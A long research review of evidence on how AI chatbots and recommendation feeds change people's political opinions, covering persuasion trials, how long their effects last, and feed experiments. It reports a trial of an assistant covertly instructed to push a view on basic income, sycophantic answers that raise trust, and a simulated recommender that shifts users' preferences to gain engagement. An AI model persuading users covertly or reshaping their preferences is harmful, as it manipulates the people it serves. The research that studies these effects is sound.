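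After eight weeks, the persuasive assistant had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale. The DeGroot model would predict a growing effect if every shift lasted, but the weekly surveys showed no clear growth. This is a weak test of whether shifts accumulate, because four in ten people in the persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the weekly estimates were too imprecise to reveal slow growth.

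The effect may also fade. It was 0.10 standard deviations among people who'd had an opportunity for such a conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who'd had one in the previous week. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures as causal, since people who talk about the economy more often may differ in other ways. Follow-ups after deliberate persuasion also found fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

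### How far past stability applies to AI

The panel results don't set an upper limit on how much AI could change beliefs. They record how people reacted to influences between 1968 and 2021, most of which were brief, inconsistent or cancelled out by others. Vaisey and Kiley say that settled attitudes could still change for good if circumstances did, and changing attitudes to gay rights show that many adults can revise a view within a few years when the pressure is strong and mostly in one direction. A chatbot that people consult every day for a decade could apply that kind of pressure.

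Even fading effects can add up to a lasting shift if people remain exposed to the source. In the Friedkin-Johnsen example, people stay at 0.59 for as long as they keep using the chatbot. The effect Velez and colleagues measured after eight weeks was about half the size of the average person's lasting change over a decade in Lersch's panels, though nobody knows how much of it would have persisted.

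The evidence puts the burden of proof on anyone who forecasts lasting change. For example, a forecast might say that chatbots will raise average support for rent caps from 0.50 to 0.70 in ten years. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3, that is a shift of 0.67 standard deviations, nearly ten times the average that Lersch found. A forecaster who reaches that figure by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations is assuming that the changes will last, although adults' changes of opinion usually have not.

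The most direct test would be to give whole circles of friends a chatbot, take it away, and keep surveying them. Under the DeGroot model, the friends would keep each other at their new opinion, whereas under the Friedkin-Johnsen model they would return to their old one. Giving the chatbot only to scattered individuals wouldn't distinguish the two models, because those users would drift back under both.

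## Measuring how people respond to AI systems

Researchers have now run large randomised trials of how people respond to AI systems, so forecasters no longer have to guess the weight people give an AI from experiments between people. In most of these trials, participants rate a statement, talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A comparison group also rates the statement twice but doesn't have the persuasive conversation, so careless answers and general drift affect both groups equally. The Groningen experiments had no comparison group.

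### The effect of one conversation

Three sets of trials measured attitudes to policies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders on ten UK policies. After Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial of covert persuasion, some of the voters who had used an ordinary assistant had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

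The table puts the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trial | Comparison group | Average shift toward the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, leading models of 2025 | No persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat with an AI about a non-political topic | 13.9 points |
| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | Chat with an AI about an unrelated topic | 12 points |

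*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. People moved less in a US presidential race, where many had probably made up their minds, than in Canada and Poland. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters moved just over two points toward Donald Trump. The shifts in those two other countries averaged about ten points.

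To calculate a weight from a shift, a forecaster also needs to know what position people attribute to the AI, which these trials didn't measure. Suppose people start at 50 on average and shift 12 points after an AI argues for a policy. If they place the AI's position at 100, they give it a weight of 0.24. If they think its position is more moderate, at 75, the weight is 0.48. Under the DeGroot rule, the first population would end at 100 and the second at 75.

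The results count against any rule that gives each source a single fixed weight. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, while a conversation with it moved them about 9. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by about 3 points in how far they moved people. All of them argued for the same side, so the differences came from what they wrote and how they wrote it, which the averaging rules don't include.

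Weights measured between people would also be too low for a chatbot that argues. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, randomly recruited members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI by 13.9. The AI lost its lead over the debaters when the researchers limited its messages to the debaters' length and speed.

Forecasts that assume Bayesian updating leads people to the truth also do badly here. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Bayesian updating requires people to judge how likely a source is to make a claim when the claim is false, and these participants apparently couldn't.

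#### From attitudes to votes and actions

Small changes of scale can make the same effect look very different. Velez and colleagues also counted how many people supported a basic income of $1,500 a month, as if it were on a ballot. The conversation that moved average attitudes by 12 points on a 100-point scale changed the share of people in support by 21 percentage points.

A measure that ignores direction can mislead even more. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people's beliefs changed by an average of about 16 points after talking with GPT-4o, but that average includes movement in either direction. The standardised effect was small, at 0.17. A forecaster who treated the 16 points as the AI's influence would be counting a lot of ordinary inconsistency in people's answers as persuasion.

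Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations can change behaviour, such as signing petitions, but that those with the largest effects on attitudes didn't have the largest effects on behaviour. A forecaster therefore can't use an update rule fitted to attitudes to predict how many people will sign or vote.

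### How much of the effect remains

Most of the shift in belief fades within months. The table includes a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran before their main trial. In the pilot, they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account.

| Time since the conversation | Trial | Share of the effect remaining |
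|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Velez and colleagues, pilot | 58% |
| 1 month | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 36% to 42% |
| 5 to 8 weeks | Velez and colleagues, pilot | 35% to 48% |
| 9 weeks | Velez and colleagues, pilot | 16%, not distinguishable from zero |
| 5 to 10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues | 14% |

David Rand, one of the researchers on the US election experiment, said about a third of the effect remained after a month, according to an AFP report in The Star (2025).

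The last row of the table is the most useful for a long-range forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. Among those people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero.

These figures are hard to fit with a constant rate of fading. If 39% of a shift survived each month, the 12.9 points would have shrunk to 0.12 after five months and to practically nothing after ten. The measured 1.9 points is at least 15 times what constant fading would leave, and even the bottom of the confidence interval is more than three times that amount.

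That is a problem for the simplest form of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Once the conversation ends, a person with a stubbornness of g loses the same share of the remaining shift in every round, until nothing is left. The DeGroot rule makes the same prediction for a single user whose friends' beliefs haven't shifted. Either rule could be fixed by making part of the shift permanent, or by letting people drift back at different speeds, so that those who drift slowly account for most of what remains after ten months. These two versions predict different results after five years, but the longest follow-up ended at ten months.

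The one-month and ten-month figures aren't exactly comparable because they come from different models and issues. The pilot data are also noisy. The 9-week estimate of 0.03 standard deviations has a standard error of 0.04, so the apparent drop from 35% at week 8 to 16% at week 9 may be due to chance.

#### Conspiracy beliefs

The effect in the best-known earlier study lasted much longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 discuss it with them. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and remained about that much lower two months later. In a review that Velez and colleagues cite, the average effect of AI dialogues on conspiracy beliefs was 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

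Beliefs about facts may last longer than attitudes. A person who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong can remember the explanation, while later news can change her feelings about a tax or a benefit. The social media pilot offers weak evidence for this. After eight weeks, the effect on people's belief that scientists agree social media is harmful was 56% of its original size, compared with 35% for all five questions together. But this was only one of the five questions, and its effect was no longer statistically significant a week later.

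The effects on people's actions faded at least as fast as the effects on their attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a non-political chat. About four and a half months later, the researchers asked participants to make a new donation decision and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation.

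### Second and later conversations

As in the Groningen experiments, the DeGroot rule predicts that a second conversation will add somewhat less than the first, and the Friedkin-Johnsen rule predicts a steeper decline. A clean test would randomly assign people to one, two or ten open conversations about the same issue, but none of the trials described so far did that.

In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, partly because the assistant rarely tried to persuade. According to the conversation logs, people in the persuasion group had about 65 conversations each with the assistant, but it argued its assigned side of basic income in only 1.2 of them on average. A forecaster who multiplied the effect of one persuasive conversation by the total number of chatbot conversations would overestimate the effect by a factor of more than 50, even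 before accounting for how it fades over time.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who heard more of the arguments were persuaded more, and concluded that they were not. They used each person's conversations from before the trial to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to make the arguments. The third of people with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the assistant's effect was no larger in the first group.

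That test was too weak to support the conclusion. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, each would have moved people by about 0.03 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 1.2), and the expected difference between the two groups would also be only about 0.03. If predicted exposure was roughly bell-shaped, the effect the researchers estimated should then have risen by about 0.014 for each standard deviation of exposure. Their confidence interval runs from −0.045 to 0.038, so the result is consistent both with effects that add up fully across conversations and with effects that don't add up at all.

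Other studies have followed people over repeated conversations without settling the matter:

- Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who discussed the same topic with the same model every time. The participants reported how much each conversation had changed their opinion, but there was no group without conversations, and fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset.
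- In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which followed people for a month, their agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Belief in misinformation fell, but people got no better at spotting it for themselves.
- *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports increasingly large shifts when people met similarly biased content several times, in formats that included search results, a simulated Twitter feed and a simulated voice assistant. Total shifts that grow with exposure fit every rule discussed here, however. Only the size of each additional shift can separate the rules.

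Within a single long conversation, each extra exchange has less effect. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked the stances of people and chatbots turn by turn. Both changed their stances less often as the conversation went on, and from about the 21st turn they mostly kept the same ones. Many people ended by reaffirming their original stance. An averaging rule without an anchor also predicts smaller steps, but it predicts that the two sides will end up agreeing, so these reaffirmations favour a rule with an anchor.

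Repeated use could also change the weight. In the four weeks before the covert persuasion began, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The opinions of people who trusted it more later shifted further (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), though the difference could easily be chance. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that after five days of asking chatbots for advice, people with a personalised chatbot sought advice and shared information differently from the others. If trust keeps rising with use, a model with fixed weights will underestimate the effect of later conversations. No trial has followed trust and opinion together for long enough to check this.

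### People who disagree with the AI

The AI trials offer little support for either bounded confidence or repulsion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different kinds of human persuader. A strict confidence bound narrow enough to affect the results would have left most of those opponents' views unchanged.

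*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial with spoken conversations, also found strong effects in one condition among people who had disagreed at first. In the comparison group, which no AI had tried to influence, opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.94, so careless answers can't account for much of the movement in the other groups.

Plain averaging doesn't fit well either, because it predicts that the people who disagree most will move furthest. Velez and colleagues always had the AI argue against the participant's side, so participants with stronger views were also farther from the AI. If the average participant was one point from the middle of the five-point scale and the AI was at the opposite end, they were three points apart. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, which would imply a weight of 0.16 on the AI's position. Each extra point of distance should then have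 added 0.16 points, or about 0.12 standard deviations, to the shift. Instead, the effect fell by 0.078 standard deviations per point (standard error 0.039).

The fall was not reliable when the researchers left out neutral participants, so it is weak evidence that people discount distant sources, though better evidence against a fixed weight. The data fit a curve that rises with distance and then flattens or dips, as in the second Groningen experiment. They would also fit a Friedkin-Johnsen model in which people with strong views are more stubborn, and we can't distinguish the two from these trials.

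In this trial, the side the AI argued for mattered more than the gap between its position and the participant's. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. A rule based only on that gap would predict the same shift for a supporter and an equally firm opponent.

Reports conflict on whether talking with an AI system affects people who already agree with it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that voters became firmer in their support after talking with a chatbot that favoured their own candidate, while Science News reports that such conversations had little effect. If someone already rates a candidate 95 out of 100, the rating can rise by only five points, so even a strong effect would be hard to detect.

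None of these trials varied the AI's position at random. The AI took a side and participants brought their own starting opinions, so the distance between the two was confounded with how strongly people felt and how much they knew. Researchers could take people who hold the same view on the minimum wage and randomly assign them to an AI that argues for either a small increase or a very large one. They could also vary which political side people associate with the AI, since the experiments on human sources left open whether group identity triggers rejection.

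### Systems that are not trying to persuade

In most conversations with AI systems, people ask for things like help with a letter or a second opinion on a decision, rather than argue. They may still adopt a view from the conversation.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed both what people wrote, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that biased autocomplete suggestions also shifted attitudes in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes moved toward the AI's position even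 among people who used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American.

In the model of AI editing by Tsirtsis and colleagues, editing a post has no direct effect on the writer's own opinion, and the editor applies only to users who adopt it. These experiments suggest that the writer's opinion shifts before any reader's does, and that it can shift even if the writer accepts no edits. The model would be better if it included this direct effect, but the experiments can't show how large it is in the long run because both measured attitudes soon after a single writing task. The researchers also chose the AI's bias, which may be stronger than that of an ordinary writing tool.

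#### Feedback between people and AI

The lock-in and averaging models both assume that an AI learns from people who then learn from the AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested such a loop in experiments with 1,401 participants. AI systems tended to amplify biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased. The amplification was greater than in interactions between people. Participants changed 32.7% of their answers when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and 0.3% when it matched.

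Averaging describes the people in this loop reasonably well, since they moved toward a source that differed from them, but it doesn't describe the AI. The AIs in the models by Rodrigo and by Acemoglu and colleagues average people's beliefs, so neither can be more extreme than everyone it learned from. An AI that exaggerates a small shared bias can pull a whole population outside its original range of beliefs. The simulated authority in the lock-in study by Qiu and colleagues may have done something similar.

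*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* is the closest thing to a replication. It randomly assigned people to AI advice that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or was neutral. Advice that reinforced stereotypes made people's judgements more stereotyped, and advice that challenged stereotypes reversed the pattern. The effect was about as large in the third experiment, which used descriptions written by GPT-3.5, as in the second, which used unexplained recommendations.

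This supports the claim that people follow a biased AI, but it doesn't test the full loop, because the researchers set the bias themselves. It also compares judgements made with and without AI advice, but people who follow advice while it is on the screen may return to their own views when it disappears. Judging faces or character traits is also very different from holding an opinion about rent caps, on which people have allies, interests and a history.

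Flattery can also have unintended effects. A review, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, summarises an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else and more trusting of the AI. The lock-in model requires rising trust, though the experiment didn't measure trust on that model's scale.

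### From paid studies to everyday use

Critics have good reasons to doubt that effects of 10 points or more would occur outside a study.

**Paying participants for their attention may inflate measured effects.** In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people could leave after two exchanges and still get their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so money alone didn't keep them there. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) excluded 27% of complete submissions from its first session after quality checks, which suggests that inattention among online participants may also reduce measured effects.

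Still, the type of participant seems to matter. Velez and colleagues first tested their models on 1,000 people from Prolific, an online research panel, and one conversation about basic income moved them by 0.56 to 0.82 standard deviations. A similar conversation moved the voters in the main trial by 0.36. The voters had also been answering questions about basic income for weeks, which may have made their answers more stable, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the panel.

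**The studies force people to have the conversation.** This is the most serious objection, and field evidence supports it. Under covert persuasion, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and added features to create more. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. Velez and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of US conversations in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation.

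Rare exposure explains only part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers adjusted for people the assistant never reached, the effect was still only 0.068. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, so the people it reached got a much weaker version of the argument.

A company could make its assistant push harder, but users may notice. Even the restrained assistant left people 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other participants during the trial. But the trial tested one instruction to the model over eight weeks, and it doesn't show what happens when people come to rely on a chatbot for most of their political information.

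**People sometimes report the beliefs they think the experimenter wants.** Participants often knew what the AI was doing. Those in the election experiments, for example, knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues reply that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. Their argument applies to the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 could be real persuasion that faded, politeness, or both. The donations are better evidence because people gave up money, though they gave it right after the conversation and from a bonus the researchers provided.

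**Developers have since replaced the systems used in the 2025 trials, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.** Among models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.8 points. The newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did somewhat better than the best 2025 models, but the issues and participants also differed. So far, better models have added a few points per conversation. Changes in how often people discuss politics with chatbots could matter much more, because such conversations are now rare.

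**Real campaigns have opponents.** In these trials, one AI argued for one side and nobody answered it. Under averaging, a second AI arguing the other side with equal weight would cancel much of the movement, and under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule the public would stay close to where it started. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in US general elections, where voters hear from both sides. The 1.9-point shift that remained after five to ten months is some evidence that ordinary news and argument don't erase the whole effect, but nobody was campaigning against the AI's particular arguments. A direct test would give the same people two chatbots that disagree, and vary which one they hear first and how often they hear each.

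## Checking earlier forecasts about recommendation feeds

Recommender systems choose which posts and videos people see on platforms such as Facebook, X and YouTube. Researchers predicted that these systems would change people's preferences, and others have since run large experiments on feeds. Recommenders are therefore the best available case for comparing a forecast about how machines influence people with field evidence.

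The forecast starts from the fact that companies usually train recommenders to increase engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. A recommender can do this by learning what people like, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training for long-run engagement creates a real incentive to change people's tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people who hold them respond more strongly. For example, a woman who watches a mix of cooking and housing videos might click on half of the videos she sees. If she became a fan of angry videos about landlords, she might click on most of the videos she sees.

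### Estimating a shift before launch

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate such shifts before they launch a recommender. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what she chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate her preferences from her record. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network learns by predicting her next choice, using an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices.
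3. Simulate the new recommender. The computer generates a set of items it would show, predicts the user's choice, adds both to her record and repeats.

Earlier simulations used hand-written rules for how users change, whereas this network infers the changes from data. The method still needs the right formula for how users choose, and the old records must cover enough different feeds for the network to predict reactions to a new one.

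The company then has to judge whether the predicted shift is a problem. Engagement is no help, because a recommender that completely replaced someone's tastes would score well as long as she kept clicking. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare her actual preferences with "safe" ones:

D = the sum over all rounds of (value of her choice by her actual preferences − value of the same choice by her safe preferences)

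They use two versions of the safe preferences, the ones the user started with and the ones she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random. In their simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two. If a recommender shifts a user's preferences from 130° to 270° and she picks an item at 270°, her choice has a value of 1 under her new preferences and −0.77 under her original ones, which adds 1.77 to D. Subtracting D from the reward during training penalizes such shifts.

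The table gives the total value of simulated users' choices under three recommenders. The short-sighted one maximises immediate engagement, and the other two maximise engagement over many rounds.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

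The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things worth nothing by their original tastes. The penalty fixed most of this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but a company would certainly notice.

When they scored the two long-run recommenders with the learned model instead of the simulated users' true preferences, the recommender with the penalty still scored higher, but by less than it should have. The recommender without the penalty got a combined score of 8.9, when its true score was 6.3. A company using this method could therefore pick the safer of two recommenders and still underestimate how much the riskier one changes people.

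### The assumed rule for users

All of these users were simulated, and their preferences changed by a rule adapted from an economic theory. In each round, a user tends to adopt preferences that will make her enjoy the feed she expects. In judging the items she expects to choose, she gives 90% of the weight to her current preferences and 10% to the new ones. She also expects future feeds to contain even more of whatever is most common in the current one. Her preferences therefore tend to drift toward what her feed shows most.

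Carroll and colleagues also made simulated users' choices more predictable in two regions of the circle, especially around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the incentive to manipulate would have an effect, and that real users may change in other ways. The simulation supports the claim that a recommender can exploit changeable preferences, but it provides no evidence on how changeable people's preferences are.

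Forecasts that feeds will polarise people also depend on the update rule, as in the simulations by Keijzer and colleagues. In a 2020 simulation, Chitra and Musco applied the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to a network whose owner keeps adjusting it to show people opinions they agree with, and polarisation rose. A feed that hides opposing views stops two camps from moving closer together under averaging rules, but stops them from driving each other further apart if the rule assumes that opposing views repel people.

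### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta researchers ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta couldn't block publication of the results.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. After three months, their issue polarisation, political knowledge and affective polarisation (hostility toward the other party) hadn't changed significantly.

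*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports a second three-month experiment, which removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news and knew less about the news afterwards, but Princeton SPIA reports no change in their political attitudes.

The third experiment tested the idea of an echo chamber, where people mostly hear from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. Among 23,377 users, none of eight measures of political attitudes changed significantly over three months, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

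People's taste for like-minded posts didn't fade either. They were more likely than the comparison group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. If feeds had created that taste and it depended on constant exposure, it would more likely have weakened somewhat.

### Twenty-three minutes of video

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in total, run on a purpose-built copy of YouTube's interface. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other.

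The slanted recommender changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their policy views. All but two of the estimated effects on those views were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, with shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, the recommenders gave people quite similar experiences. The slanted one raised the share of videos from a participant's own side by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each participant made four choices, so the increase was about a quarter of a video per liberal and about half a video per conservative. Even quite persuasive videos would therefore have produced only a small difference.

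The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a feed radicalises people by showing them increasingly extreme material. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or didn't, and the two versions had the same effect on their views. Moderates' views did depend on which side the videos took. Liu and colleagues say their results can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or among a small group of susceptible people.

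### One week and seven weeks on X

Two experiments on X did find changes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 American users for seven days during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. In one experiment the extension moved these posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them.

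After the week ended, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be very small, but chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of similar size.

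Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's algorithm on 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched to the chronological one, and others kept the feed they had.

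Switching on the recommendation feed moved opinions on policy and current events, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
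|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm switched off on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | Reshared posts removed on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or increasingly extreme videos | About 23 minutes | Almost none |
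| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts removed or added on X | 7 days | About 2 degrees out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on or off on X | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none detected when switched off |

What the researchers altered explains this pattern better than how long the experiments ran, since the longest experiments found no effect and a one-week experiment found one. Nyhan and colleagues cut posts of every kind from like-minded sources, including family news and hobbies, from 143 to 92 a day on average. About 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw was political, so the change may have removed three or four political posts a day. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the most hostile political posts among people who saw a lot of politics. Their participants had been seeing roughly 17 such posts a day, and the first experiment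 removed about nine in ten.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. If a feed moves everyone a little to the right, Republicans become more extreme and Democrats more moderate, so a measure of polarisation may barely change. The results for X's own algorithm agree with those from Facebook and Instagram on affective polarisation. But Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions about policy and the news, which are probably easier to change.

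#### Switching off is not the reverse of switching on

The most important difference may be that people in the Facebook and Instagram experiments had already been using algorithmic feeds, so those experiments could only measure the effect of removing them.

If switching X's algorithm off had an effect equal and opposite to switching it on, it would have moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a liberal direction. The estimate was 0.02 in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal within seven weeks.

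Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched it on began following more of them. Posts by these accounts also appear in the chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people assigned to stay on the chronological feed.

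Most opinion dynamics models leave this out because they keep the influence weights fixed. In the earlier Friedkin-Johnsen example, people start at 0.5, have a stubbornness of 0.1, and settle at 0.59 when a source at 0.8 has a weight of 5%. If the source disappears, they return to 0.50, but they fall only to 0.56 if they have started following accounts that preserve half of its influence. An experiment that removed the source would then measure less than half of its effect, no matter how long it ran.

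This explanation isn't certain, because the people who switched the algorithm on had previously chosen the chronological feed and were older and better educated on average than those who switched it off. Adjusting for such traits didn't change the result, but other differences, such as a stronger desire for control, could have affected how they responded. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the study doesn't directly show how long the new opinions last. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effects on Facebook depended on how many years people had used it.

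### Direction, size and timescale

Field evidence supports the claim that feeds can change what people choose and sometimes what they think, but it gives much less support to the forecast that feeds will polarise people. X's algorithm moved opinions to the right without increasing hostility between parties, and showing Facebook users less like-minded content didn't reduce that hostility. Feeds can increase hostility when they contain more hostile posts, but Piccardi and colleagues found that these posts didn't significantly affect engagement, and that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. If that is true in general, the incentive to make users hostile may be weak, although a larger study could still find an effect on engagement.

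None of these experiments tested Carroll and colleagues' central claim that recommenders trained for long-run engagement make people's preferences easier to satisfy. People who switched on X's algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the algorithm may just have been better at finding posts they already liked. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to a long-run or a short-sighted recommender for several months, then show everyone the same set of posts. If the forecast is right, the first group's choices should have become more alike or easier to predict.

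The simulated long-run recommender moved most of its users to a new part of the circle, whereas the largest comparable effect in the field is 0.12 standard deviations, on X. If support for rent caps has a standard deviation of 0.3, an effect of that size would raise the average from 0.50 to 0.54. This is not trivial, because it is larger than the lasting change Lersch found over an average decade, but nobody has shown that the effect on X lasts.

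As in other opinion dynamics models, a round has no length in days, so the forecast gives no date for the shift. Multiplying a short-run result doesn't give a reliable timescale either. At 2.1 degrees a week, removing hostile posts would produce a shift of about 110 degrees in a year on a 100-degree scale. Some effects also fade quickly. Participants who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

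### A three-month test of a ten-year forecast

Suppose like-minded posts on Facebook make people 0.5 standard deviations more hostile to the other party than they would otherwise be. Suppose also that cutting these posts by a third would eventually remove a third of that effect, or 0.17 standard deviations. What a three-month experiment finds then depends on how quickly people change:

| Time for half of the change to happen | Change after 3 months |
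|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.146 standard deviations |
| 1 year | 0.027 |
| 5 years | 0.006 |

In all three cases, like-minded posts have an equally large effect in the long run. Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect a change of 0.019 standard deviations in affective polarisation, so they would probably have found the first two effects and missed the third. Their null result is therefore strong evidence against a large effect that develops within about a year, but it provides almost no evidence about one that takes five years to reach half its full size.

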